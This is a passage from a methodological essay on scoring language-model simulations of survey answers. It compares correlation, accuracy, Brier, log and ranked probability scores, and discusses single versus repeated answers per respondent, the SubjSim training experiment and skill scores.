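A language model may not be the best tool for reproducing such structure. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) audited 37 language models in *Plausible but Not Valid*, and the best scored 0.81 on a combined measure of realism. A statistical model fitted to other respondents' answers, without a language model, scored 0.82, and real answers from the same people scored 0.89. They consider a language model good enough to find the direction of an effect in a pilot study, but recommend the statistical model for working out how many participants a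 study needs. They found no support for replacing a human sample.

### Correlation with human results

Many researchers test a simulated study by the correlation between simulated and human effects. Multiplying all the simulated effects by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the correlation. Suppose three messages change people's support for a policy by −2, 1 and 3 points, and the simulated changes are 5, 20 and 30 points. The correlation is 1 and the ranking is right, but the simulated effects are far too large, and the first message appears to raise support when it actually lowers it.

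Bang and colleagues found something similar when they simulated an experiment on how news stories affect support for government spending. With ordinary demographic personas, the effects simulated with Qwen had a correlation of 0.85 with the human effects. But the average effect on support for spending on the story's topic was 0.64 standard deviations in the simulation and 0.10 in people. Hullman and colleagues cite two larger comparisons, with correlations of about 0.85 and 0.5, in which the simulated effects were also too large on average.

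Correlation ignores scale, which is an advantage for a campaign that only wants to pick the best of several messages. The exaggerated effects in the invented example still lead to the right choice. Correlation also suits someone who wants to rank people, which is why the digital twins with full survey histories looked better on correlation than on accuracy. But a model can get a high correlation over many messages mostly by telling very good ones from very bad ones, without ordering the top few correctly. Hullman and colleagues warn that simulated rankings are coarser than they look. In one set of experiments they cite, a model got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, and both failures were among the smaller effects.

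It also matters whether the correlation is calculated across people or across questions. Zhang and Ma found correlations mostly below 0.30 across people for each question, but medium to large correlations across questions for each person. A twin can do well across questions with no knowledge of the person, because some questions get higher answers from nearly everybody. Only the correlation across people shows whether a simulation can tell people apart, and it also determines the gain from prediction-powered inference.

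### The scorers' reply

Supporters of proper scoring rules can accept most of this evidence and answer that the researchers should have scored combinations of answers instead of each answer separately. The invented debt example has four possible combinations, which a Brier score can treat as four options. The true distribution then has an expected score of 0.50 and the random assignment 0.75, although the two tie on each question separately. Wu and Xiao scored combinations in this way for their simulated populations.

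Twenty yes/no questions have more than a million possible combinations, but the log score can still handle them. The probability of two answers is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, so

−ln q(a, b) = −ln q(a) − ln q(b | a).

A researcher can ask the model to predict a person's first answer, reveal the real answer, ask it to predict the second, and so on. The sum of the log scores is a strictly proper score for the whole questionnaire. But it applies to only one order of questions, and a model like Jev may imply a different population in another order.

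The two-draw formula also works for simulators that only give answers. One can replace |X − Y| with a distance between two completed questionnaires. If that distance is a count of the questions on which they differ, the old problem returns, because the count is a sum of separate scores for each question. Taking the square root of the count avoids this. In the debt example, the true distribution then scores 0.35 and the random assignment scores 0.43.

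Testing the use can itself be a kind of proper scoring. Suppose a user takes the action that would have the lowest expected loss if the prediction were true, and the score is the loss that follows with real people. If the prediction is the true distribution, this action does have the lowest expected loss, so no other prediction can score better on average, which makes the score proper. It usually isn't strictly proper, because predictions that lead to the same action get the same score. For the campaign that calls people only if their chance of support is above 80%, predictions of 50% and 60% score the same because neither leads to a call.

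This argument doesn't apply to some common tests of use, such as checking whether a simulated experiment and a human one both find a significant effect. The result of that check depends on how many participants the researcher simulates, because even a tiny simulated effect becomes significant with enough of them.

A proper score for combinations is still an average, so it can improve while the error in one combination remains large. When Jev used its simulated credit-card answers to predict car loans, the total variation distance for the whole set of combinations fell from 15.3% to 13.5%, but the share with both debts remained 12 points too low. A bank that needs this share has to check it directly. A proper score also doesn't remove Hullman and colleagues' worry about new questions, because researchers can compute it only where people have already answered. A test of the use has the same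 limit, since a simulation that picked the right message in last year's campaign may fail on this year's issues.

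## Whether one recorded answer per person is enough

Someone who says yes to a survey question today might say no next week. Wang and colleagues treat a recorded answer as one draw from that person's distribution of possible answers, and argue that one draw contains too little information to evaluate or train a model. Their argument combines two problems. Accuracy can't distinguish some good models from bad ones, however many answers a survey collects, and a handful of answers gives unreliable results under any score.

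### Three cases against accuracy

Take their graduate student, who has to say what matters most in choosing a job. Suppose the student's true probabilities are 40% for salary, 30% for stability, 20% for personal interest and 10% for work-life balance. Wang and colleagues compare a perfect model, which predicts exactly these probabilities, with a model that is certain of one option:

1. The other model is certain of salary. Both models have the same top option, so they get the same accuracy whatever the student answers, although their total variation distances from the truth are 0 and 0.60.
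2. The other model is certain of stability, and the student answers "personal interest". Both are wrong and score zero, although the second model's distance is 0.70.
3. The other model is again certain of stability, and the student answers "stability". The certain model is right and the perfect one is wrong, so the worse model ranks first.

The tie in case 1 would remain if the student answered a thousand times, and the remedy is a different score. Cases 2 and 3 are accidents of looking at a single answer, and proper scores can suffer from the same kind of accident. In case 3, the Brier score is 0.70 for the perfect model and 0 for the certain one. Over many students with the same probabilities, such accidents average out:

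| Model | Correct answers | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40% | 0.70 |
| Certain of salary | 40% | 1.20 |
| Certain of stability | 30% | 1.40 |

Accuracy correctly ranks the third model last but never distinguishes between the first two. The Brier score ranks all three correctly, even with only one answer per student.

### The subjectivity coefficient

Wang and colleagues measure how much a person's answers vary by the *subjectivity coefficient*. In its normalised form, for a question with K options, it is

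s = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln K.

This coefficient is the normalised entropy that *SimBench* uses for groups, applied to one person, so it is 0 for someone who never wavers. The name is slightly misleading, because such a person gets 0 even on a subjective question, such as whether there is life after death.

The coefficient sets a minimum error for any model that is certain of one option. With three or more options, the model's total variation distance from the truth is at least (s ln K − ln 2) / ln(K − 1). The student's coefficient is 0.92, so the minimum is 0.53. The best such model is certain of salary and has a distance of 0.60. The bound is weaker for people who waver less, and on a four-option question it is zero or below for anyone whose coefficient is 0.5 or less.

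The paper claims that ranking models reliably would require a number of repeated answers per person at least proportional to K²ˢ. For the student, this is about 13 times an unknown constant. If this were true in general, ordinary surveys would be useless for ranking models.

The proof in the appendix covers a much narrower situation. K is large, all K options are almost equally likely, and each of the two models assigns all its probability to a different option. The actual probabilities of those two options differ by an amount proportional to K^−1.5, which is about 0.2 percentage points with 100 options if the proof's constant is 1. Finding the better model does then take a number of answers proportional to K², but it is only barely better, so choosing the wrong one would make almost no difference. The appendix doesn't prove the formula for people with intermediate coefficients. It also covers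 only one person and one question, while a benchmark can pool answers from many people.

### Many people, one answer each

Pooling answers across people works because a model's expected Brier score on one answer is its squared distance from that person's own distribution, plus an amount that is the same for every model. In example A, where everyone has a 60% chance of saying yes, the overconfident model (90/10) scores better than the faithful one on anyone who says yes. It therefore ranks first in 60% of tests on a single person. With ten people it ranks first in 17% of tests, and with 100 people in less than one in a thousand. Smaller differences need more people. The score gap between a prediction of 60% and one of 55% reaches about two standard errors with roughly 1,500 people.

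For ranking models, it is even better to spend a fixed budget on new people than on repeated answers. Suppose a researcher can afford T answers and collects m from each person. The difference between two models' scores varies between people, with variance B, and between occasions for the same person, with variance W. The average difference then has variance

(B + W/m) / (T/m) = (mB + W) / T,

which is smallest when m is 1. This assumes that finding another respondent costs no more than asking the same one again.

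Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved a similar result for the accuracy of models that sort items into two classes. Benchmark designers often collect several labels per item and take the majority. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time, which strengthens the evidence from each item by about a third. Labelling three times as many items once each helps more, improving the ratio of signal to noise by a factor of about 1.7. The theorem holds for large budgets, apart from some unusual patterns of error and cases where unlabelled items are expensive. A numerical search over nearly five billion configurations found no exception at smaller sizes. The theorem assumes that every item has a correct label, so it doesn't directly cover opinions.

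*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) seems to recommend the opposite. It fitted simulations to five datasets in which several people had rated each item, such as a social media comment or a chatbot conversation. The smallest total number of answers that allowed a reliable comparison of two models almost always included more than ten answers per item, and measures that use the full distribution did better with more answers per item. But all the paper's measures first summarise the answers to each item, either by a plurality vote or as the share of people who gave each answer, and a few answers give a poor summary. A proper scoring rule can be applied to each answer separately, so it doesn't need that summary.

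#### What single answers can't show

One answer per person is enough to rank the available models, but not to find out how much better a model could do. Suppose that in one population everyone would say yes on 60% of occasions, while in another 60% of people always say yes and 40% always say no. A survey that asks each person once gets the same results from both, and a model that predicts a 60% chance of yes for everyone has an expected Brier score of 0.48 in both. No model could do better in the first population, but in the second a model with enough information about each person could reduce the score to zero.

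A second answer from each person fills this gap, at least on average. In the first population, a person's two answers would disagree 48% of the time, and in the second they never would. If the two answers are independent draws from an unchanged distribution, the rate of disagreement equals the average Brier score of a model that predicts each person's distribution exactly. Retest consistency therefore determines the lowest possible Brier score, though not the highest possible accuracy. That lowest score would be 0.205 for the General Social Survey questions on which Park and colleagues' participants gave the same answer both times in 79.5% of cases.

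Two answers still reveal little about any particular person. Someone who says yes twice may always say yes, or may say yes only 60% of the time.

### Training on single answers

Wang and colleagues prove that training on single answers with the log score as the penalty pushes a model to assign 100% probability to each person's recorded answer, if the model can fit every training example independently. This is overfitting, which is a separate problem from evaluation. If the model must give similar people the same prediction, and their answers are random draws, it gets the best log score by predicting the share of them who give each answer. Testing on new people would also expose the overfitting, because a model that is certain of a wrong answer receives an infinite penalty.

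Single answers can be good training data. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a large 2025 comparison in which two simple methods beat more complex ones. One trained models on the share of annotators who chose each label, and the other treated each annotator's label as a separate example. The datasets had several annotators per item, though, so the training data included their disagreement directly.

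### The SubjSim experiment

To test models against personal distributions, Wang and colleagues built a dataset called SubjSim. They recruited 193 people through a university's online forum, most of them young and university-educated, and asked them 30 questions about themselves. The participants then answered 100 opinion questions with unordered options, adapted into Chinese from seven large survey programmes. They answered each question by distributing balls among the options, and the number of balls rose from 10 for two options to 20 for six or more. An option's share of the balls serves as the probability that the person would choose it.

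The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on 165 of the participants and tested it on the other 28. During training, the model saw only the option to which each person had given the most balls. It learned to reproduce that option in ordinary fine-tuning, and to favour it over the others in two kinds of preference training, DPO and PPO. Another method, DSA, fitted the answer shares of demographic groups. The researchers' own method, SALT, replaces each person's answer with the answer shares among similar people, using a larger group of them where the model's predictions are more spread out. A simpler variant replaces each person's answer with the answer shares among all the training participants.

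| Training (lower scores are better) | KL | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.28 | 0.285 | 0.575 |
| DPO | 6.88 | 0.269 | 0.550 |
| PPO | 4.14 | 0.259 | 0.540 |
| DSA | 3.39 | 0.234 | 0.494 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.29 | 0.152 | 0.395 |
| Everyone's answers pooled | 0.39 | 0.093 | 0.307 |
| SALT | 0.29 | 0.083 | 0.272 |

SALT scored best on every measure, but simple pooling achieved about 90% of SALT's improvement over ordinary fine-tuning in KL divergence and 72% in total variation. Most of the benefit came from showing the model that people disagree, and a smaller part came from identifying which people are similar.

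The paper's results contradict its statement that neither kind of preference training improved on the untrained model. PPO improved all three measures, while DPO improved Jensen–Shannon and total variation but made KL much worse. KL probably got worse because DPO pushed the probabilities of the options it treated as wrong close to zero, which KL penalises heavily. For example, if a person's true split is 80/20, changing a prediction from 40/60 to 99.99/0.01 halves the total variation distance and slightly lowers the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but quadruples the KL divergence.

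The smaller differences in the table are less certain than they look. The researchers calculated confidence intervals by resampling the 2,800 test cases as if they were independent, but the cases come from only 28 people. Such dependence can matter a lot. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for raters' behaviour across items raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 in one chatbot-safety dataset. SALT's lead over ordinary fine-tuning would probably hold up in a stricter analysis, but DPO's small gains might not.

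#### Top options are not random draws

The training labels also differ from the single answers in the paper's theory. Suppose everyone gives six of ten balls to "yes". If each label were a random draw from the person's distribution, 60% of the labels would be "yes", and a prediction of 60% would get the best log score. But SubjSim records the top option, so every label is "yes" and a prediction of 100% gets the best log score. Neither more participants nor pooling would fix this. If someone splits the balls evenly, the label is always the option listed first.

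Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore have done badly because it memorised individual answers, because the labels hid people's uncertainty, or both. SALT used the same labels, and probably did well because participants' top options varied enough that the share of people choosing each option resembled many individuals' own uncertainty. Researchers could test this directly with the existing data by drawing each training label at random, with probabilities set by how the person allocated their balls, and repeating the fine-tuning. A large improvement would suggest that the labels were the cause.

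### Calibration to a majority

Many datasets reduce a group to one answer, as SubjSim does with each person. Several people label an item, and the researchers keep only the majority's label. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) explains why this distorts *expected calibration error*, a common measure that sorts predictions by the model's confidence in its top answer and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If the majority's answer counts as correct, a model that predicts the exact answer shares is always right but rarely fully confident. In example A, the faithful model is 60% confident and 100% accurate, so its error is 0.40, while the caricature's error is zero.

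The researchers demonstrated this on a dataset in which 100 people judged how the two sentences in each pair relate. In one pair, the first sentence describes an elderly woman at a loom, and the second states that she is sewing. Given the first sentence, 35 people judged the second correct, 34 judged it incorrect, and 31 chose neither. A predictor that used the exact shares for every pair had a calibration error of 0.25. The language model RoBERTa had a lower error of 0.14, which fell to 0.03 after the researchers softened its probabilities.

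The problem comes from the majority label, not from calibration itself. If the label is instead one randomly chosen person's answer, the faithful model in example A is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, makes the same distinction for yes/no labels. When a cut-off turned probabilities into labels, a perfect model's calibration error stayed at 0.115 in samples of 500 to 10,000. When labels are random draws, the error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

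Baan and colleagues propose three measures that compare a model with people item by item:

- The entropy error is the difference between how spread out the model's prediction is and how spread out people's answers are. It ignores which options are popular, so a prediction of 40/60 in example A has no error.
- The ranking score is the share of items on which the model puts all the options in the right order of popularity.
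- The distribution error is the total variation distance between the prediction and people's answer shares.

Softening RoBERTa's probabilities lowered the average distribution error only from 0.26 to 0.22, although it had seemed to fix the model's calibration almost completely. It produced fewer very bad predictions but also fewer nearly perfect ones. The distribution error is a total variation distance, so it isn't a proper scoring rule against a single answer, though the researchers call it proper. It therefore suits large groups better than individuals.

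#### Doubt about people and doubt within them

In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024), Baan, Fernández and colleagues argue that one distribution can't express both the variation among people and a model's uncertainty about its own prediction. They recommend using the distribution for the variation and separately estimating how likely the model is to be wrong.

Variation in answers can come from people who waver or from people with firm but different views. More information about each person can improve predictions of firm views, but it can't remove wavering.

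### Do ball allocations or retests measure wavering?

A ball allocation shows how a person's answers would vary only if the person knows this and reports it. Someone who gives six of ten balls to "yes" may mean that the arguments for "yes" are slightly stronger, and may still say yes every time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the allocation doesn't measure how often a person would choose each answer if asked repeatedly. They used balls instead of asking repeatedly because people remember their answers, think about the question again or get tired.

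Retests record actual answers, but they mix wavering with real changes of opinion. Bang and colleagues therefore treat the human retest correlation as a lower limit on how reliable people's answers are. It may not be a lower limit when the interval is short, because people can remember and repeat their first answers, which raises the correlation. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports a retest correlation of 0.61 over about four weeks, from 2,058 people and 49 questions, after subtracting each question's average answer. *Plausible but Not Valid* uses 0.78, pooled from published studies. Differences in questions and statistics may explain much of this gap, so neither figure gives a general rate of wavering.

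Comparing a model's retest figures with people's can also mislead, because a model can have realistic reliability and still vary too little, both between personas and between runs. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), GPT-5-mini answered repeatedly as the same personas, and differences between runs accounted for 17.5% of the variance in its answers, close to the 22% implied by a human reliability of 0.78. But the model's answers had only 62% of the variance of people's answers to the same questions, and the variance between runs was only about a tenth of the total human variance.

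Asking people who have allocated balls to also answer the ordinary survey question would show what the balls measure. If the balls reflect how likely people are to choose each option, about 60% of those who give an option 60% of their balls should choose it when they have to pick one. If 95% do, the balls exaggerate wavering, and SubjSim's top options are closer to real survey answers than random draws would be. A result of 60% would still leave open whether each person wavers or has a firm answer that the balls predict poorly. Asking the ordinary question again some weeks later would help to decide. On a yes/no question with a 60/40 split, the two answers should agree about 52% of the time if people waver, and almost always if their answers are firm.

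A third answer could help separate wavering from lasting change. If people waver around a stable position, their first and third answers should agree about as often as their first and second, but if their opinions are drifting, agreement should fall as the interval grows. Agreement could also fall because people forget their earlier answers, so researchers would also need to reword the questions for some participants to make those answers harder to repeat from memory.

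## Which proper score to use

Every strictly proper score ranks the true distribution first. Real models all miss it by some amount, and proper scores can disagree about which miss is worse. Suppose 10% of a town opposes a building plan. One model puts the opposition at 1% and another puts it at 20%. The table shows how much each adds to the expected penalty of a perfect prediction:

| True opposition: 10% | Extra Brier penalty | Extra log penalty |
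|---|---|---|
| Model that predicts 1% | 0.016 | 0.144 |
| Model that predicts 20% | 0.020 | 0.037 |

The Brier score ranks the 1% prediction first because it is 9 points from the true share of 10%, while the 20% prediction is 10 points away. The log score ranks the 1% prediction far behind because 1% is a tenth of the true share, while 20% is only twice the true share. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) describes the same contrast for rare events, where the Brier score depends on absolute differences and the log score on relative ones.

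The better ranking depends on what the town would do with the prediction. If it would hold a public hearing when opposition exceeds some threshold, the 1% model leads to the wrong decision for thresholds between 1% and 10%, and the 20% model for thresholds between 10% and 20%. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score weights a threshold c in proportion to 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. The log score therefore suits someone who would act on the views of a very small minority.

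Few benchmark designers know their readers' thresholds, and *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) finds no clear criterion for preferring one proper score to another. The choice often makes little difference to an average over many questions. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, looked at exams in which 1,030 Stanford students assigned probabilities to the four possible answers to each of 15 questions. The students' rankings by total log score and by total quadratic score (the Brier score with its sign and scale changed) had a correlation of 0.991. On one question, though, a tenth of the students would have dropped by at least 21% in the ranking under the quadratic score. Such reversals are a risk in a comparison on one question, though probably a fairly small one in a benchmark with hundreds of questions.

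### The log score and predictions of zero

*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that the sum of a model's log scores over independent answers is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to all of them together. If 1,000 people each answer one question and one model's average log score is 0.02 better than another's, the better model gave the full set of answers about 500 million times (e²⁰) as much probability. A difference of 0.02 in the average Brier score has no such interpretation.

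The log score's other attraction is that a model can't safely ignore a view that some people hold. Suppose 3% of people give a certain answer:

| Predicted share (true share 3%) | Extra Brier penalty | Extra log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.0018 | infinite |
| 15% | 0.0288 | 0.080 |

When a simulation predicts that nobody gives an answer that a few people do give, the Brier score barely penalizes it, while the log score gives it the worst possible score. That is a good reason to use the log score when checking whether a simulation leaves people out.

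But an infinite penalty makes averages useless, so researchers usually raise zeros to some small floor, and the size of the floor then affects the result:

| Floor that replaces 0% | Extra log penalty |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 |
| 0.1% | 0.073 |
| 0.01% | 0.142 |
| 0.0001% | 0.280 |

With a floor of 1%, the model that ruled the answer out ties with the one that predicted 1%. With a floor of 0.1%, the model that ruled it out still beats the one that predicted 15%, but with a floor of 0.01% it loses. Because the ranking depends on the floor, a log score for predictions that include zeros means little unless the researchers also report the floor.

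A floor on predicted probabilities can make the log score improper if the probabilities then add up to more than 100%. Suppose a researcher raises 0% to 1% but leaves the other option at 100%. If 2% of people give the rare answer, a model that predicts 0% gets an expected log score of 0.092, while the correct prediction gets 0.098 (lower is better). On a yes/no question, a model gets a better expected score by predicting 0% for any answer whose true share is less than about 2.7 times the floor. Lowering the other option to 99% removes this advantage.

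It is better for the people who build the simulation to do the smoothing. They can mix a small amount of the uniform distribution into every prediction, use other questions to choose that amount, and have the result scored with an unmodified log score. If the scorer does the mixing instead, developers can improve their scores by exaggerating their predictions to offset it.

Zeros also arise by chance when researchers count simulated answers. If a faithful model gives an answer 3% of the time, there is about a 5% chance that none of 100 independent simulated respondents will give it. In a survey of 60 questions that each have one such answer, the chance of at least one infinite penalty is about 95%. The Brier score avoids this problem, and the two-draw formula can estimate it from simulated answers without smoothing. It is also less vulnerable to bad data, since one respondent who ticks an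 absurd option by mistake can add at most 2 to a model's total.

### Locality against symmetry

Theorists have tried to settle the choice by listing properties that a good score should have. One candidate is *locality*: the score should depend only on the probability of the answer the person gave. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, considered a scientist who has to report a distribution for an unknown quantity. If the scientist's reward is strictly proper, local and sufficiently smooth, it must have the form

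A ln q(x) + B(x),

where q(x) is the probability (or probability density) the scientist gave to the true value x, and A is positive. B doesn't depend on the report, so it can't affect how reports rank. In other words, the reward has to be the log score. For questions with a fixed list of options, Bickel credits an earlier proof to Shuford and colleagues in 1966. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, shows that their result doesn't need the smoothness condition.

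Locality rules out scores that depend on how a model spreads probability among the wrong options, as the Brier score does. Suppose a student answers "salary" to the question about what matters most in choosing a job. One model gave salary 40% and stability 60%. Another gave salary 38% and split the rest equally among the other three options. The first model has the better log score (0.92 against 0.97) because it gave the actual answer more probability, but its Brier score is much worse (0.72 against 0.51) because it put all its remaining probability on one wrong option. On yes/no questions, the two scores can't rank the models differently for a single answer, since the probability of "yes" determines the probability of "no".

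Bickel worries that students would find such a result unfair, which is a serious problem for an exam. It seems less serious for a survey, because the 60% for stability is also a prediction about similar students, some of whom will choose stability or another option. A later essay on Bernardo's theorem concedes that locality is harder to justify than propriety. The theorem also depends on a strict definition of locality. *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2011) studies proper scores that may also use the probabilities of neighbouring outcomes.

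Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, started from a different list of four desirable properties and reached the opposite conclusion, proving that only the quadratic score, apart from changes of scale, has all four. Bickel describes one of them, *neutrality*, as the requirement that the extra penalty for predicting Q when P is true should equal the extra penalty for predicting P when Q is true.

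Suppose one group is unanimous and another has 3% dissenters. Predicting 3% dissent in the unanimous group adds 0.03 to the expected log score, while predicting unanimity in the other group makes it infinite. Each mistake adds 0.0018 to the expected Brier score. Selten wanted to compare competing theories in experiments, where it seems reasonable to treat the theories symmetrically.

Symmetry is less clearly desirable when scoring predictions of opinions. Leaving out real dissenters may well be worse than inventing a few, and the log score penalizes it more. But the log score's penalty for leaving them out is infinite, which is much harder to defend, because it makes leaving out one person in 10,000 as bad as leaving out half the group. Neither theorem settles which score to use, because each proves only that anyone who accepts its conditions must also accept its score.

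### Scores for ordered answers

The log and Brier scores both ignore the order of the options. The *ranked probability score*, the rule behind the Cramér distance, takes account of it. On a scale from 1 to N, with F(j) the predicted probability of an answer of j or lower, the penalty for an answer y is

RPS = Σ (F(j) − [y ≤ j])², summed over j = 1 to N − 1,

where the square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. It amounts to asking a series of yes/no questions (is the answer 1? is it 2 or lower?) and adding up the squared errors. In example B, where people's answers spread symmetrically around 3, the penalties are:

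| Person's answer | Share of people | Faithful model | Caricature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 5 | 20% | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| 2 or 4 | 40% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The faithful model comes first under the ranked probability score, whereas the caricature does under the Wasserstein distance to a single respondent's answer. Both measures use the same cumulative differences, but the ranked probability score squares them. Squaring shrinks the faithful model's fractional differences and leaves the caricature's unchanged, because those are all 0 or 1.

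On an ordinary agree–disagree scale, this is usually the most sensible of the three scores. A researcher who cares most about the line between disagreeing and agreeing can give that line more weight. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues show that weighted versions of the corresponding distance remain proper.

#### Polarised opinion

The ranked score has a weakness when opinion is polarised. Suppose half of a group strongly disagrees with a statement and the other half strongly agrees. One model gets the balance between the camps wrong, and another gets the balance right but invents moderates who don't exist:

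| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Extra Brier | Extra log | Extra RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True shares | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong balance | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Invented moderates | 30% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.10 |

The ranked score puts the model with invented moderates first, although 40% of its simulated people hold positions that nobody in the group holds. The other two scores put it last. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, traces this kind of result to how the continuous version of the ranked score treats the median. A prediction gets its lowest penalty when the outcome falls at its median, even if it gave that outcome zero probability. A model that correctly predicts 50% for each end of the five-point scale gets a penalty of 1.0 whatever the person answers, even a 3, to which it gave zero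 probability.

Du also compares two imperfect forecasts of a quantity that follows a bell curve, one too wide and the other too narrow by the same factor. The log and quadratic scores rank the wide forecast first, but the continuous ranked score ranks the narrow one first. Du notes that this doesn't hold for every kind of distribution, but it shows that a proper score can rank an overconfident model above an underconfident one when neither is right. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) argues against using the ranked score even for football results, which are ordered, with a draw between a home win and an away win.

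Du recommends always reporting the log score, partly because it is the only score that can be interpreted directly, in terms of probabilities and bits of information. This advice goes too far for yes/no questions, where the Brier score measures the average loss over all decision thresholds, but it is good for polarised opinion. Reporting the log score next to the ranked score would make it immediately clear that the predicted moderates don't exist.

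### Two experiments with forecasts of events

Two experiments from 2026 show how much the choice of proper score can matter. Both concern forecasts of events, not opinions, so they don't show how large the effects would be in a simulated survey.

Turtel and colleagues used five strictly proper scores to train the language model GPT-OSS-120B. The yes/no questions came from news stories and covered events such as a candidate winning an election or a government lifting a tariff by a certain date. The researchers used 7,076 questions for training and another 965 for testing. For each training question, the model received only news from before a cut-off date and made eight forecasts. Training then made the forecasts with better-than-average scores more likely.

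Besides the log and Brier scores, the researchers used the less common spherical score and two scores that emphasise particular thresholds: Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasises probabilities near 50%. Their Brier score counts only the squared error on "yes", so it is half the size of the version that adds up both options. Lower is better in every column:

| Score used in training | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error |
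|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 |
| No training | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 |

Training on any of the five scores was better than no training, and four of them produced almost equally accurate models. Beta(8,8) did clearly worse, perhaps because most of these events were unlikely and it puts little weight on low probabilities. Before rounding, the models trained on the Brier and log scores each had the best result on the score they were trained on, but this is weak evidence that developers should train on whichever score they will use for testing.

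The researchers repeated the log and Brier training three times each with different random seeds, and the results don't support that conclusion. On average, the log-trained models did slightly better on both scores. They were also better calibrated, with an average error of 0.043 against 0.066, though the worst-calibrated log-trained model was no better than some of the Brier-trained ones. A statistical analysis suggested that the Brier-trained models used more information about the outcomes, while the log-trained models had less bias and random variation.

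The researchers in this experiment also limited all probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which capped the log penalty at about 6.9. They note that this weakened the penalty for extreme overconfidence. The results therefore apply to the log score with these limits, and different limits might have produced a somewhat different model.

#### When better models get worse scores

In the other experiment, the choice of score reversed the conclusion. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested whether more capable language models make better forecasts. They simulated games of Freeciv, in which players build rival empires. They stopped each game partway and described it to the models. Some questions had yes/no answers, such as whether the Romans' treasury would exceed its earlier level. Others asked for the future amount itself, which the models gave as five percentiles.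 They scored these percentile forecasts with the *continuous ranked probability score*, which extends the ranked score to numbers.

On the yes/no questions, more capable models had better Brier scores, with a rank correlation of 0.45 between capability and accuracy. On the numerical questions, more capable models did worse at the longest horizon, where the correlation was −0.42. That estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02.

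The format of the questions doesn't explain the reversal, which also appears when both scores are applied to the same forecasts. For four quantities that often collapse during a game, such as treasury and territory, the researchers also calculated yes/no probabilities from the same percentiles. The correlation was 0.50 under the Brier score and −0.50 under the continuous ranked score.

The more capable models responded to rapid growth by raising their highest percentiles, which were far too high when the growth collapsed. A yes/no question tests only one threshold, so a 90th percentile twice the true value can score the same as one a hundred times the true value, whereas the continuous ranked score adds up the errors at every threshold in between. The effect also depends on the kind of growth. The correlation was −0.62 in simulated epidemics with exponential growth, but 0.61 in a comparison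 with steady linear growth and similar crashes.

An ordinary survey question leaves much less room for such a reversal, because a five-point scale has only four thresholds and the ranked score can't exceed 4. Questions about amounts, such as how much people would pay for a product, are closer to the experiment. But researchers also discard thresholds when they merge a five-point scale into "agree" and "don't agree". A Brier score on the merged answers tests only one of the four thresholds, and the model that scores best on it may do worse than another model on the whole scale.

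For opinion data, the ranked score is a reasonable default for ordered options, and the Brier score is a reasonable default for unordered ones. Researchers should add the log score when a model states its own probabilities and missing a small minority would matter. They should also choose their main score before seeing the results, so that they can't pick the one that favours their model.

### Skill scores

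Raw scores aren't comparable across different sets of questions, because some questions divide people more than others and because the penalty for an uninformed guess depends on the number of options. A model that gives every option an equal share gets a Brier score of 0.50 with two options and 0.80 with five. Its log score rises from 0.69 to 1.61.

A skill score, which measures improvement on a baseline, is safest when researchers calculate it from averages:

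skill = 1 − (model's average penalty / baseline's average penalty)

A model that is always certain and correct has a skill of 1, and one that only matches the baseline has a skill of 0. Bickel's rescaling of the log and quadratic scores, which gives equal shares a score of 0, is a skill score of this kind. Skill gives a much better idea of what a model achieved than the raw score does. In the experiment by Turtel and colleagues, always predicting 27%, the share of training questions with a "yes" outcome, would have scored about 0.204. Relative to this baseline, the untrained model's score of 0.186 is a skill of about 9%, and the log-trained model's score of 0.165 is a skill of about 19%.

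Skill scores don't make different questions fully comparable, though. Suppose one model predicts 60/40 on a question that people answer 60 to 40, and another predicts 70/30 on a question that people answer 90 to 10:

| | Brier score | Skill against equal shares | Skill against the true shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction of a 60/40 question | 0.48 | 4% | 0% |
| 20-point miss on a 90/10 question | 0.26 | 48% | −44% |

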